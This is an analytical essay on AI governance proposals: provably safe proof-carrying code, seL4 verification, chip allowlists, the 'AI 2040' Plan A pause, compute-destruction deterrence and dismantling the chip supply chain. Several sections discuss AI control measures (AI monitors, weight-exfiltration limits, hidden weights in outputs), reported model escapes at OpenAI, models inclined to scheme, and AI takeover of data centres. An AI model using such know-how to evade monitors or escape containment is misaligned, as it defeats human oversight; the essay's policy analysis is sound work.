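Requiring software to come with a mathematical proof would replace some of these negotiations. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Tegmark and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, propose hardware that runs only "proof-carrying code", a program that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. They want a global standard under which AI chips would check such proofs. The computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for much simpler properties.

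They compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a new drug. For AI, society would agree on the standards and the hardware would enforce them automatically. A superintelligent program would face the same check as any other, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem.

A login program is a convenient example. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A simple specification for the login program alone might be:

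*For every username u and every password p, if login(u, p) opens the account, then p is the password stored for u.*

Here is a program that should meet it:

*Look up the password stored for u. If p is the same, open the account. Otherwise, refuse.*

The proof has two cases. If p matches the stored password, the program opens the account, which the specification allows. If p does not match, the program refuses, which the specification also allows because it only restricts when an account may open. Every possible input belongs to one of these cases, so the program meets the specification. Testing could hardly establish this, because there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ passwords of eight keyboard characters, and trying them all at a million a second would take 210 years.

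Suppose the programmer secretly added a master password that opens every account. Entering it would open an account even if that account's stored password was different. This contradicts the specification, so there is no valid proof that the program meets it, and the checker would reject the program without any information about its author.

However, the proof guarantees only that the program meets the specification. A program that never opens any account would also meet it. A second line, requiring the program to open the account when the password is right, would fix that. But a thief who has learned the password would still get in, because the specification doesn't cover who enters the password. The specification also doesn't require the password to be hard to guess, so even a perfectly verified program could accept an obvious one. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code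 meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

An intruder might also avoid the login program and get in through a flaw elsewhere. Proving that nobody can enter the computer by any route would require a mathematical description of the entire machine. Tegmark and Omohundro's specification requires this description, which is much harder to write than the line above.

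### Why a hostile author doesn't matter

A proof that takes years to find can be checked quickly. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for MetaMath, a system that can express nearly all of mathematics. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. In an agreement between rival governments, each could write its own checker, run it on its own machines and accept a proof from the other side, or from an AI it did not trust. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

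Searching for the proof takes the most computation, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each step offered two choices, a 40-step proof would have 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Finding the right halfway point first would leave two 20-step searches, with about 2.1 million candidates in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be good at finding these intermediate goals, much as experienced programmers split a large program into parts they can reason about separately.

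They also argue that proof is the only way to be sure a system is safe. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if a safety property holds, a proof of it exists. If no proof exists, some sequence of events breaks the property, and a powerful AI might find that sequence. The logic is correct, but the proof might be far too long for anyone to find or store. A regulator without a proof then couldn't tell a dangerous system from a safe one that nobody knows how to verify.

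### What formal verification has achieved

The best-known achievement of formal verification is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. According to *PROMISE* (2026), the seL4 project produced the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that the proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour, and that later work extended it to data confidentiality and integrity.

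Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who carried out the proof, reported in 2009 that it ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). The Linux kernel now has around 40 million lines. If the labour grew only in proportion to the code, a similar proof for Linux would take 92,000 person-years.

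The seL4 proof also has limits. The *Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* explains that the proof does not cover complex parts such as memory management, which lie outside the small kernel. Klein and colleagues also had to assume that the hardware behaves as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers revealed that many modern processors could leak secrets through small differences in timing, and a proof about a program's logic does not rule out such leaks.

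AI has since begun to do some of the proof writing. Tegmark and Omohundro reported in 2023 that a system at Meta could prove 82.6% of MetaMath theorems, but said that no AI could yet verify software without human help. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that a computer could check.

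By 2026 several groups were testing AI on seL4. *PROMISE* used 223 seL4 theorems and counted a theorem as solved only if the new proof also passed a final check of the surrounding theory. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combined a language model that suggests the next proof step with fixed rules that repair its mistakes. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also used language models to prove theorems from seL4.

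These experiments test AI on writing proofs, the part of the work that made verifying seL4 so slow. But the task is easier than verifying new software, because people had already written the kernel and its specification, divided the problem into separate theorems and proved each one. The experiments therefore don't show that an AI can decide what needs to be proved.

### From login programs to AI

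Anyone can see how the three-sentence login program works, but nobody can tell what a frontier model will do by reading the perhaps trillion numbers that make it up. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, but they expect that most of the powerful programs people run under their scheme will not be neural networks.

They would use neural networks to discover methods and then convert those methods into ordinary code that a machine can verify. They argue that this need not make the result any weaker, because neural networks are special for how well they learn, not how they calculate afterwards. One way to convert the methods is to have the AI explain its own knowledge as code, but they concede that this might require human-level AI, and by then it could be too late. Another is to have a second AI examine the network from outside.

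Nobody has converted anything like a frontier language model into verified code. If governments required a proof of the whole system today, they would ban every leading model, including those that a frozen list would leave in use. This stopping point would be stricter than either cap on training computation.

A weaker rule would require a proof only for a program that surrounds the model and controls what it can do. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an inscrutable AI could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would not start without such a proof. *Keep the Future Human* gives an off-switch as an example of something developers might prove, and says such proofs are already possible for quite short programs and simple properties.

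But the specification still has to cover the harm people want to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of requirements are that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. A programmer could come closest to specifying "never escapes", by writing a rule about which files and network connections a program may use. Even that rule might not have covered OpenAI's September escape, which began with a configuration error. A proof about the code that confined the model would have helped only if it had also covered the settings. For "never lies", someone would have to define mathematically what the model believes. For "never invents bioweapons", they would need a test that distinguishes dangerous molecules from harmless ones, which biologists can't always do without an experiment.

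Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with simpler problems than how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". They would first secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories against AI systems, then AI chips, chip factories and chip supply chains. Much of this would be worth doing even if nobody ever verified a powerful AI, because it would make the world harder to attack. That might allow AI to become somewhat more capable before catastrophe became likely.

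### A chip in its owner's hands

Tegmark and Omohundro write that verified hardware would make it "provably physically impossible" to break the rules. The proof would apply to a mathematical model of the chip, but the real chip would be in a building that its owner controls. A government could open the chip, alter it or interfere with its manufacture. Designers can make a chip erase its secret keys when it detects tampering, but Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable tamper detection and provable hardware among the unsolved problems.

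Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee that a chip can withstand an attack by a capable government. A government could practise the attack in secret on a copy of the system. He therefore assumes that neither side will trust advanced chips that the other side made. Each would use its own devices to check the records, and guards and cameras would watch the site. His system would detect forbidden work afterwards, whereas an allowlist on the chip would prevent it. But his system would be easier to introduce, since inspectors could add it to existing data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a system built into the chips might require owners to replace insecure chips.

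When a record does not match, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. As with other treaties, if inspectors accept innocent explanations too easily, cheats will use them, but if they treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps that end with a clear finding of error or malice.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a system cannot remove the need for trust. The parties still rely on each other's first declaration of chips, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the bodies that settle disputes. Monitoring can show whether a country is complying, but it gives the country no reason to keep complying when its leaders or its relative power change. This is a strong objection to the claim that the system needs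 no trust, but a weaker objection to the system itself, because arms-control treaties have also worked with imperfect trust.

A government that expelled the inspectors would keep its chips and models, as it would under the draft treaty. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, Krueger told the Canadian committee that verification might include a "white list" of permitted AI systems. But he would rather stop making the chips altogether, because he considers technical verification more complicated and less robust.

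### Freedom to use a personal computer

An allowlist also gives someone the power to decide what other people's computers may run. Hobbyists who run old server hardware at home worry that regulators will eventually restrict them too. They may want to modify a model, write an unusual program or keep their work private, and they do not want a machine that needs an outside authority's permission to run their software.

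Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A against these fears. The plan regulates AI chips without requiring approval for every program. Its rules apply only to specialized chips, such as the $40,000 H100, and to the companies that make and house them. Ordinary chips are a poor substitute because linking many of them wastes much of their computing power. The largest training run on scattered hardware so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The blog compares the rules to those for controlled medicines, which exasperate doctors and patients but do not raise prices much and have not turned the world into a police state.

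It also points out that governments already control more than most people realise. In January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the United States began requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well those customers guard the hardware. On this view, further rules for a few large companies would change little for everybody else.

That is convincing for data centres, and would also apply to an allowlist that covered only data-centre chips. It is less convincing for future home computers. The blog accepts that if consumer hardware grew to about twice its present total, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might have to tax it or redesign it so that it could not train AI. Hobbyists fear having home computers that cannot train AI, even if nobody needs a licence to own one.

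Such a computer would also be hard to design, because training and computer graphics both depend on huge numbers of multiplications and additions. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected someone mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By May 2022 miners had software that restored the full speed. Makers of AI chips could do better with stronger security, but they would still have to limit training without disrupting games, video editing or scientific work.

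Plan A would also ban the training of new models whose weights anyone can download, which Astral Codex Ten calls a real loss of freedom. An allowlist would be more restrictive on any chip it covered, because someone who had downloaded a model before the ban could not alter it and run the new version without approval. Tegmark and Omohundro want this restriction because it would stop criminals from turning a free model into a weapon. They would apply their standard to powerful hardware and operating systems, but they don't specify how powerful a computer must be before its owner needs a proof for every program.

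## Pausing at the level of top human experts

Plan A's rules for chips and data centres prepare for a much later stop than a frozen list or the draft treaty would impose. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for an earlier scenario called AI 2027, published the full plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* proposes letting AI become as capable as the best human experts, holding it there for about five years, and building superintelligence in 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

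They wrote the plan as a story about what governments should do, without claiming that governments will do it. Astral Codex Ten, whose author Scott Alexander wrote small parts of the plan, explains that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Hamamoto, in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance and an outright race 25% to 50%. Even if the plan happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe, he says in the same interview. Bostrom's calculation for people alive today could justify taking a 15% risk, but Häggström doubts that most people would accept even 1%. The authors call Plan A only the least bad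 plan they know of.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the *AI 2040* story, American officials realise in the late 2020s that AI is moving too fast for them to govern, but they fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down alone. China is behind and would welcome an enforced agreement that keeps the two countries level. They reach a deal in 2029. Both countries then declare their computing power, and all new training stops while inspectors move the chips into monitored data centres and install equipment to check them. People can keep using existing models, probably under inference-only verification.

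Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability. Today's companies still train the models and sell access to them, but only in monitored data centres, and the two governments raise the ceiling together. The AI Futures Project wants most of the improvement to come from larger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms, because algorithms can leak to covert projects. A large model that works through problems in ordinary language is also easier to supervise than a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read.

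Around 2035, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising. By then AI matches top human experts, and data centres run millions or even billions of copies. These copies spend about five years working on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), medicine and nearly everything else.

Once everyone is very sure that they have solved alignment, governments give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can launch them on a whim or stage a coup. Politicians keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that this timing is mainly for the sake of the narrative. He would let the AIs take until 2100 if they thought they needed that long to be certain.

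Kokotajlo bases the plan on four principles, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Buying time means forbidding the rapid intelligence explosion that automated research could cause, so progress stays closer to its historical pace. Research transparency means companies publish their methods. Wide diffusion means spreading AI among many companies and countries, so no small group can use a lead to rule everyone else. Reversibility means governments can undo AI progress if the deal breaks down or the AIs turn out to be dangerous.

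Readers questioned whether anyone would sign a deal. One argued that it could make ordinary Chinese people much richer and still weaken Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Another answered that losing a race to superintelligence would put those leaders in far more danger, but conceded that they don't yet seem to see AI that way.

A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thought the US government would be more likely to nationalise the AI companies than to make a deal with China. The reader argued that politicians who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and those who didn't would have no reason to make a deal. This objection exposes a real gap in the plan, which assumes a wise American government without explaining how to get one.

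### Why the pause comes at that level

The authors expect the deal to end, so they don't want to stop much earlier. Astral Codex Ten notes that arms-control agreements tend to lapse, and concludes that the partners should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. A covert project might eventually catch up using the few chips inspectors missed, and cheaper hardware would make cheating easier every year. Like others who favour a late pause, the authors also expect better AI to do more of the alignment research.

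Proponents want to pause at this level because they think human experts can still contain AI of roughly their own ability, even if it is hostile, using measures that would not contain a superintelligence. Researchers call this containment "control" to distinguish it from alignment. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving a data centre for memory sticks. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the AI did and report anything suspicious to people. Testers would keep trying to defeat the security, and researchers would build some deliberately misaligned models, under strict isolation, to learn how they behave. If an AI escaped anyway, the people responsible for it would be ready to bargain with it.

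Alexander adds that the data centres' connections would be slow enough that copying a model's weights out would take decades, which is a severe restriction. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is 10¹² bytes. For the copying to take 30 years, the link could carry only about

10¹² / (30 × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1,060 bytes a second,

or one 1,000-token answer every four seconds. That might be enough for researchers who work inside the data centre, but a centre that served millions of customers would have to send out far more. Inspectors would then need some way to make sure that nobody had hidden pieces of the weights in the answers.

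OpenAI failed to contain weaker models in both July and September 2026. Plan A's operators should do better, because they would have purpose-built sites, years to prepare and no competitors to race. But they would also have to contain enormous numbers of far more capable systems.

One LessWrong reader thought current models had already passed the point where control works. An AI Futures Project author replied that if control failed below expert level, governments should pause at a lower level where it still worked, and that the pause would last longer if alignment took more than a couple of years.

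"Top human experts" is therefore an estimate of the level at which control stops working, and the actual rule is to stop before reaching it. That rule has the same weakness as the companies' danger thresholds, because the clearest evidence that control has failed is an AI that has escaped it. The safety margin is also thin, since on the authors' default trajectory, with no slowdown, AI takes only two months to go from top-expert level to superintelligence.

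### Whether the world could decline the next step

By 2035 both governments would have raised the ceiling several times without disaster, so raising it again might not seem frightening. One LessWrong reader could not take seriously the idea that, after ten years of running millions of human-level AIs and publishing every algorithm, the world would still have a choice about handing over power.

In the paper's model, the world economy grows faster than ever before, with output rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. Governments would share the gains through a "citizen's dividend" linked to the amount of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend would rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for falling prices.

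Growth like this could make the pause easier to bear. People who already have cures for many diseases and more money than they can spend have less to gain from superintelligence, and Alexander says growth under Plan A's slowdown would still be faster than most enthusiasts imagine it would be without one. Dickens's worry that companies will lobby hardest when AI is most valuable still applies, though they could keep selling expert-level models throughout the pause.

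Fast growth also makes small differences between countries dangerous. If two equal economies grew at 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times larger after ten years and could overpower its rival. The proposal would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. Inspectors would then have to watch factories and robots as well.

Fear of AI wouldn't necessarily stop governments from cheating on a limit on AI capability. Frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain by slightly exceeding it. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good described makes the temptation worse, because a small violation could become an overwhelming lead. Countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, but that is a different reason to expect compliance than fear. The limit would have to depend on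 inspections, penalties and habit as well as fear.

The parties would also need a way to make decisions together. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan only half of a deal because it covers in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's computing, but includes almost nothing on how the two would settle their disagreements.

A LessWrong reader imagined what this could look like. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and academics notice that its model seems oddly clever. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre in the ocean that harms fish. By the time the regulator has talked to India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method, and nothing terrible has happened. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make models more inclined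 to scheme against their users. The president, who is busy, now has to persuade several other leaders to give up a product that everyone likes.

The reader who wrote this story doubted that such regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Its fictional officials behave more like real ones than the wise government in Plan A does. Plan A hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters will improve political decisions by then. If so, voters would be taking advice from AIs on how far to trust AI before the alignment research meant to settle that question is complete.

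Séb Krier, another critic, complained that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the exact opposite is true. The reply is reasonable about capability, because the ceiling moves in steps and the plan's proponents would accept a pause at a lower level. It is weaker about the data centres and factories, which would be hard to remove once countries had built them.

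### Publishing the research

Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, while keeping the weights secret. Outsiders could then check whether a model was safe, and whether its maker had trained it to favour a political party or obey one person. Companies would also have less reason to look for new algorithms if they could not keep them to themselves. The AI Futures Project welcomes this because it wants research on algorithms to slow down.

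AI development might not slow much. A company could still profit from being first, or look for methods that work only with its own data or hardware. One reader reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Publication would help other developers. Much of modern AI is based on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. One critic of Plan A wants penalties for spreading any comparable discovery. The critic fears that a single efficient method could make limits on computing useless, a concern also reflected in the draft treaty.

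An author replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not protect the deal if the American and Chinese governments both knew such a method, since each could use it without telling the other.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defended the plan's authors on the grounds that breakthroughs of this kind, which work with far less computing than frontier models use, have been rare. The commenter would worry more if there were a reason to expect much more effort to go into finding them under Plan A. There is such a reason, because Plan A would put billions of expert-level AIs to work on alignment, and its authors accept that this work will probably improve algorithms as a side effect.

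Publishing research is also harder to reverse than running a data centre, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget a paper. A less drastic option is to let outside auditors see the research without making it public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, describes this as a more limited and less flexible system, which METR is already prototyping. The employee thinks it could achieve a lot, but that anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the AIs.

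### Mutually assured compute destruction

The proposal relies on a threat modelled on nuclear deterrence to make the deal reversible. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could most easily attack them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, and the host countries would receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. When a reader doubted that Mongolia's small electricity grid could cope, an author answered that builders would add new power stations along with the data centres.

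American chips would also work only as long as China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages, and vice versa.

Suppose the United States secretly starts training a forbidden model. Chinese monitors detect it, and China stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres in Mongolia. The United States and Canada then move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China destroys those chips to stop the United States from getting them. Both countries fall back on the chips they owned before the deal, which they have kept in storage. If both can foresee this, neither should cheat. The same arrangement would let governments reduce the world's computing power if an AI got out of control.

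Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a forerunner of Plan A, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They thought the projects behind such bids were already fairly easy to sabotage. Plan A would deliberately make data centres vulnerable to sabotage and keep them vulnerable as computing power grew.

### What happens if the deal breaks

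That growth worries Tom Davidson. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then fills its streets with dry wood to help people study the flames. The plan holds back software while computing grows about 100 times between 2030 and 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in computing would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion would be about 25 times (5²) faster if it began in 2033 rather than 2030, and about 625 times (5⁴) faster if it began in 2040.

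| Deal collapses in | Computing compared with 2030 | Explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times more | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times more | About 14 hours |

Nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion, so the last row is especially speculative. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to react. As with a frozen list of models, a country that left the deal could start using every algorithm the partners had banned. More companies and countries would also own enough computing power to try.

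Davidson points out that the harm depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one would hardly matter. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10%, the extra chips could make things much worse.

Davidson raised this problem when he commented on a draft of the paper, which offers compute destruction as the answer. He doubts that it would work. If monitors took several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheat might have copied its new model to a safe place. The cheat might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and could fly in troops to defend the data centres.

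He suggests keeping each country's armed forces far from its own data centres and training AIs everywhere to refuse to look for holes in the monitoring. These measures would help between two powers. But if Europe caught up, the United States could presumably reach only some of Europe's data centres and would have to rely on China to destroy the others.

Davidson worries most that a government able to carry out the threat would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence prevents an attack because the victim would strike back. Here, the same fear could protect the cheat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep them and join the race. His figures suggest that destruction would also leave China relatively weaker:

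| Share of the world's computing in 2040 | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the new data centres | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| With only the stored chips | 80% | 8% | 12% |

China would go from having more than half as much computing as the United States to having a tenth as much. Carrying out the threat would make sense for China only if its leaders were still convinced, perhaps ten years after signing, that a fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous for anyone to attempt.

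Destroying the data centres would not be enough, either. A country that still had its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so its rival would have to destroy those too. By then they would make up most of the economy, and destroying them would remove the source of the citizen's dividend. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American limits on its chip exports, and the resistance to destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

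As a possible fix, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat believable, but it would also make false alarms catastrophic. Cankaya observes that even a cosmic ray can make a compliant data centre's records look wrong.

Plan A could also help China win a race if the deal failed, because China would nearly catch up in computing power and would have all the published algorithms. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would end in a single global dictatorship, but he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. He remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

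Thomas Larsen, another co-author, says the extra data centres should be built only if rapid growth in computing brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and compute destruction is reliable. Davidson mainly challenges the last condition, and by Larsen's own test his argument could be enough to rule out building them.

### Plan A or a complete stop

Plan S, described alongside Plan A, would stop the development of more capable AI altogether. One of the plans' authors wrote in the LessWrong discussion that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. They say the choice depends on how long a deal would last and how useful and safe more capable AI would be during it.

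Plan S makes more sense if the deal is likely to be stable and more capable AI would either do little for safety research or bring more danger than help. Plan A makes more sense if the deal is likely to break down and more capable AI would be both helpful and containable. The paper takes the second view, with some uncertainty, and argues that even a well-run Plan S could easily collapse within a decade or so and start another race.

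These beliefs don't have to go together. Someone might expect the deal to break down and also doubt that anyone can contain expert-level AI, in which case the paper's test gives no clear answer. Davidson's argument also weakens the link between a fragile deal and Plan A. If the deal is likely to collapse, there is good reason to use it quickly, but also to avoid using it to build thousands of times more computing power for the race that follows.

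Plan S avoids that problem only if it also restricts hardware. One reader noticed that the published version would let chip factories and chip research continue, which would risk the sudden leap that Bostrom feared at the end of a pause. The reader would ban research into more efficient chips and reduce the number of factories.

Supporters of a long pause also need a reason to think a later attempt would go better. One supporter hoped that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Another wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence through genetic engineering, so that smarter and wiser people could make the decision.

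An AI Futures Project author replied that cleverer people might build superintelligence faster, and that a large rise in average intelligence was very unlikely even within 60 years. The authors prefer temporary versions of Plan S, in which governments would halt development, spend several years deciding what to do, and then resume. This is close to Plan A with a longer halt at the start.

### Letting software advance and holding back chips

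Davidson proposes reversing Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. A collapse would then be less dangerous because far less spare computing power would be available.

In the LessWrong discussion, a contributor to *AI 2040* suggested a similar variant called "Plan A*", which would keep much of Plan A but severely restrict the supply of chips while algorithms continued to improve. This might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another participant considered it one of about five plans that could compete with the published one.

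Both versions give up some of Plan A's advantages. Developers would probably have to adopt neuralese sooner, and with less capable AI to help them make it safe. Better software could also leak to covert projects. To make leaked software less useful, Davidson would favour algorithms that work only at large scale, and would design legitimate chips and software so closely around each other that the software ran badly on other chips.

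A large legal stock of chips also makes a hidden one less important. An AI Futures Project author argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A's world, but might gain a lot in a world with almost no other chips. A reader replied that a covert superintelligence would be more dangerous in Plan A's world, because it could try to take over the existing huge data centres, robots and drones. If computing were scarce, it would have to build these first, and other countries would probably notice.

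Nobody has shown which approach is safer, and Davidson isn't sure either, but he has a good argument for restricting chips first. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, governments can build more data centres later, though it will take time. If they build the data centres first and then find that they can't reliably monitor or destroy them, they will have to persuade everyone to give up extremely valuable machines.

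## Dismantling the supply of AI chips

In several posts in 2026, David Krueger proposed that governments begin by dismantling the whole supply chain behind AI computing. Krueger is a professor at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and founded Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In one of the posts, *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), he argues that dismantling the supply chain would be easier to enforce than any rule that lets AI development continue under supervision.

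### What governments would remove

Krueger's plan covers the chips that already exist. Most are in large data centres, which are hard to hide. For the rest he suggests a buyback, in which anyone who handed over an unrecorded chip would receive its price, perhaps with a large mark-up. If owners were hiding between 100,000 and a million H100s, paying double the $40,000 price of each would cost between $8 billion and $80 billion. A large government could afford that, but a state hiding chips for a secret project would have no reason to sell.

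*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that governments could halt AI chip production because few factories and suppliers exist. To make an AI chip, a manufacturer prints circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), cuts out the pieces that do the arithmetic, and joins them to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC dominates both the printing and the packaging. Krueger estimates that Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and that China's SMIC is further behind.

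The factories depend on EUV machines, which only ASML makes. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, says ASML produces about 60 a year and sells them for $200 million to $400 million each. A single German company, Carl Zeiss, makes their optics. Krueger also mentions the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which the industry melts silicon.

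Governments would compensate the companies they closed. Afterwards they might monitor former chip workers in case some tried to restart production in secret. Krueger says this would not require anything like mass surveillance. He also points out that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips. This has helped TSMC resist Chinese industrial espionage, and it would make a closed factory hard to recreate. One LessWrong reader would therefore disband the engineering teams as well as dismantle the equipment.

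### Why a ban might be easier to enforce

Krueger argues that if an agreement permits some uses of AI, each side needs to be confident that no significant share of the world's computing power is being used for forbidden ones. Inspectors have to find the existing chips and keep finding new ones as factories make them. If a shipment disappears, the US government may have lost it by accident, but China has to either believe that or consider enforcement, which could escalate to war.

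The parties also have to agree on which computations to permit. Krueger calls AI testing "largely a matter of vibes" and expects each country to favour tests that suit its own models. A frozen list of permitted models avoids some of these disputes but leaves people free to use those models for research. The agreement could fail each time the parties have to negotiate over a judgement.

His last premise is that a country that still has its chips and models can renounce the treaty and start work the same day. Training a more powerful model might take months, and adapting an existing one might take days. If the country first had to rebuild the supply chain, the other parties would probably have years to negotiate without going to war.

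Inspectors would still have to find the chips before destroying them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres, and destroying known chips cannot rule it out either. But a ban makes inspectors' decisions much simpler, because any working AI chip is a violation, whatever program it runs. A secret stock also stops growing once the factories close. Krueger's premises therefore support his claim about enforcement fairly well.

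A list of ways regulation might fail does not show that a ban is the better policy. Krueger considers three views coherent: that international regulation cannot appreciably slow AI, that stopping would work but so would subtler rules that keep more of the benefits, or that only stopping would work. He bets on the last. A LessWrong reader replied that difficulty of enforcement is only one drawback, and that somebody could accept that regulation is harder to enforce and still prefer it because it preserves more of AI's benefits. That reasoning is valid, so Krueger also needs to show that no workable regulation could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

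The same reader asked why Krueger sets political problems aside but still counts cheating against regulation, when cheating is also a political choice. Krueger answered that he assumes he can choose the policy but not how people behave once it is in force. That is a fair way to compare two policies after governments have adopted them, but it leaves out how much harder one might be to adopt.

Another reader preferred mandatory safety cases, which would keep development with commercial companies that regulators can see. This reader expected a pause to leave AI to rogue actors and secret projects, and thought the United States and China were far more likely to agree on safety standards than on giving up advanced chips.

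In *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements*, David Manheim objects to treating a stop and regulation as rivals, because national laws suit problems such as fraud and discrimination, while treaties can deal with the race between great powers. Krueger agreed and edited his post. But he still thinks a stop probably has to come before any regulation strong enough to slow AI significantly, because countries regulate more freely when they don't fear falling behind.

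### Breakout time with and without chips

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. *AI breakout time* proposes a similar rule for AI, with a target of at least two to three years. It sets the target this high because estimates are likely to be unreliable, and there should still be enough time to react if an estimated three years turned out to be one. The time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium because a better model helps to build its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up the enrichment of the rest.

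Suppose a government abandons an agreement and wants to train one model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview from November 2026, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that Astra's training probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The other steps have rough precedents:

- By xAI's account, it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre, inside an existing factory building in Memphis, in 122 days.
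- The Semiconductor Industry Association says that making and packaging an advanced chip can take up to 26 weeks.
- TSMC began to build its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later.

Adding these up gives the following breakout times, if the government builds its data centre while it waits for chips.

| What the government still has | What it has to do | Time to a finished model |
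|---|---|---|
| Chips in a working data centre | Train | 4 to 6 months |
| Chips in storage | Build a data centre, then train | 8 to 10 months |
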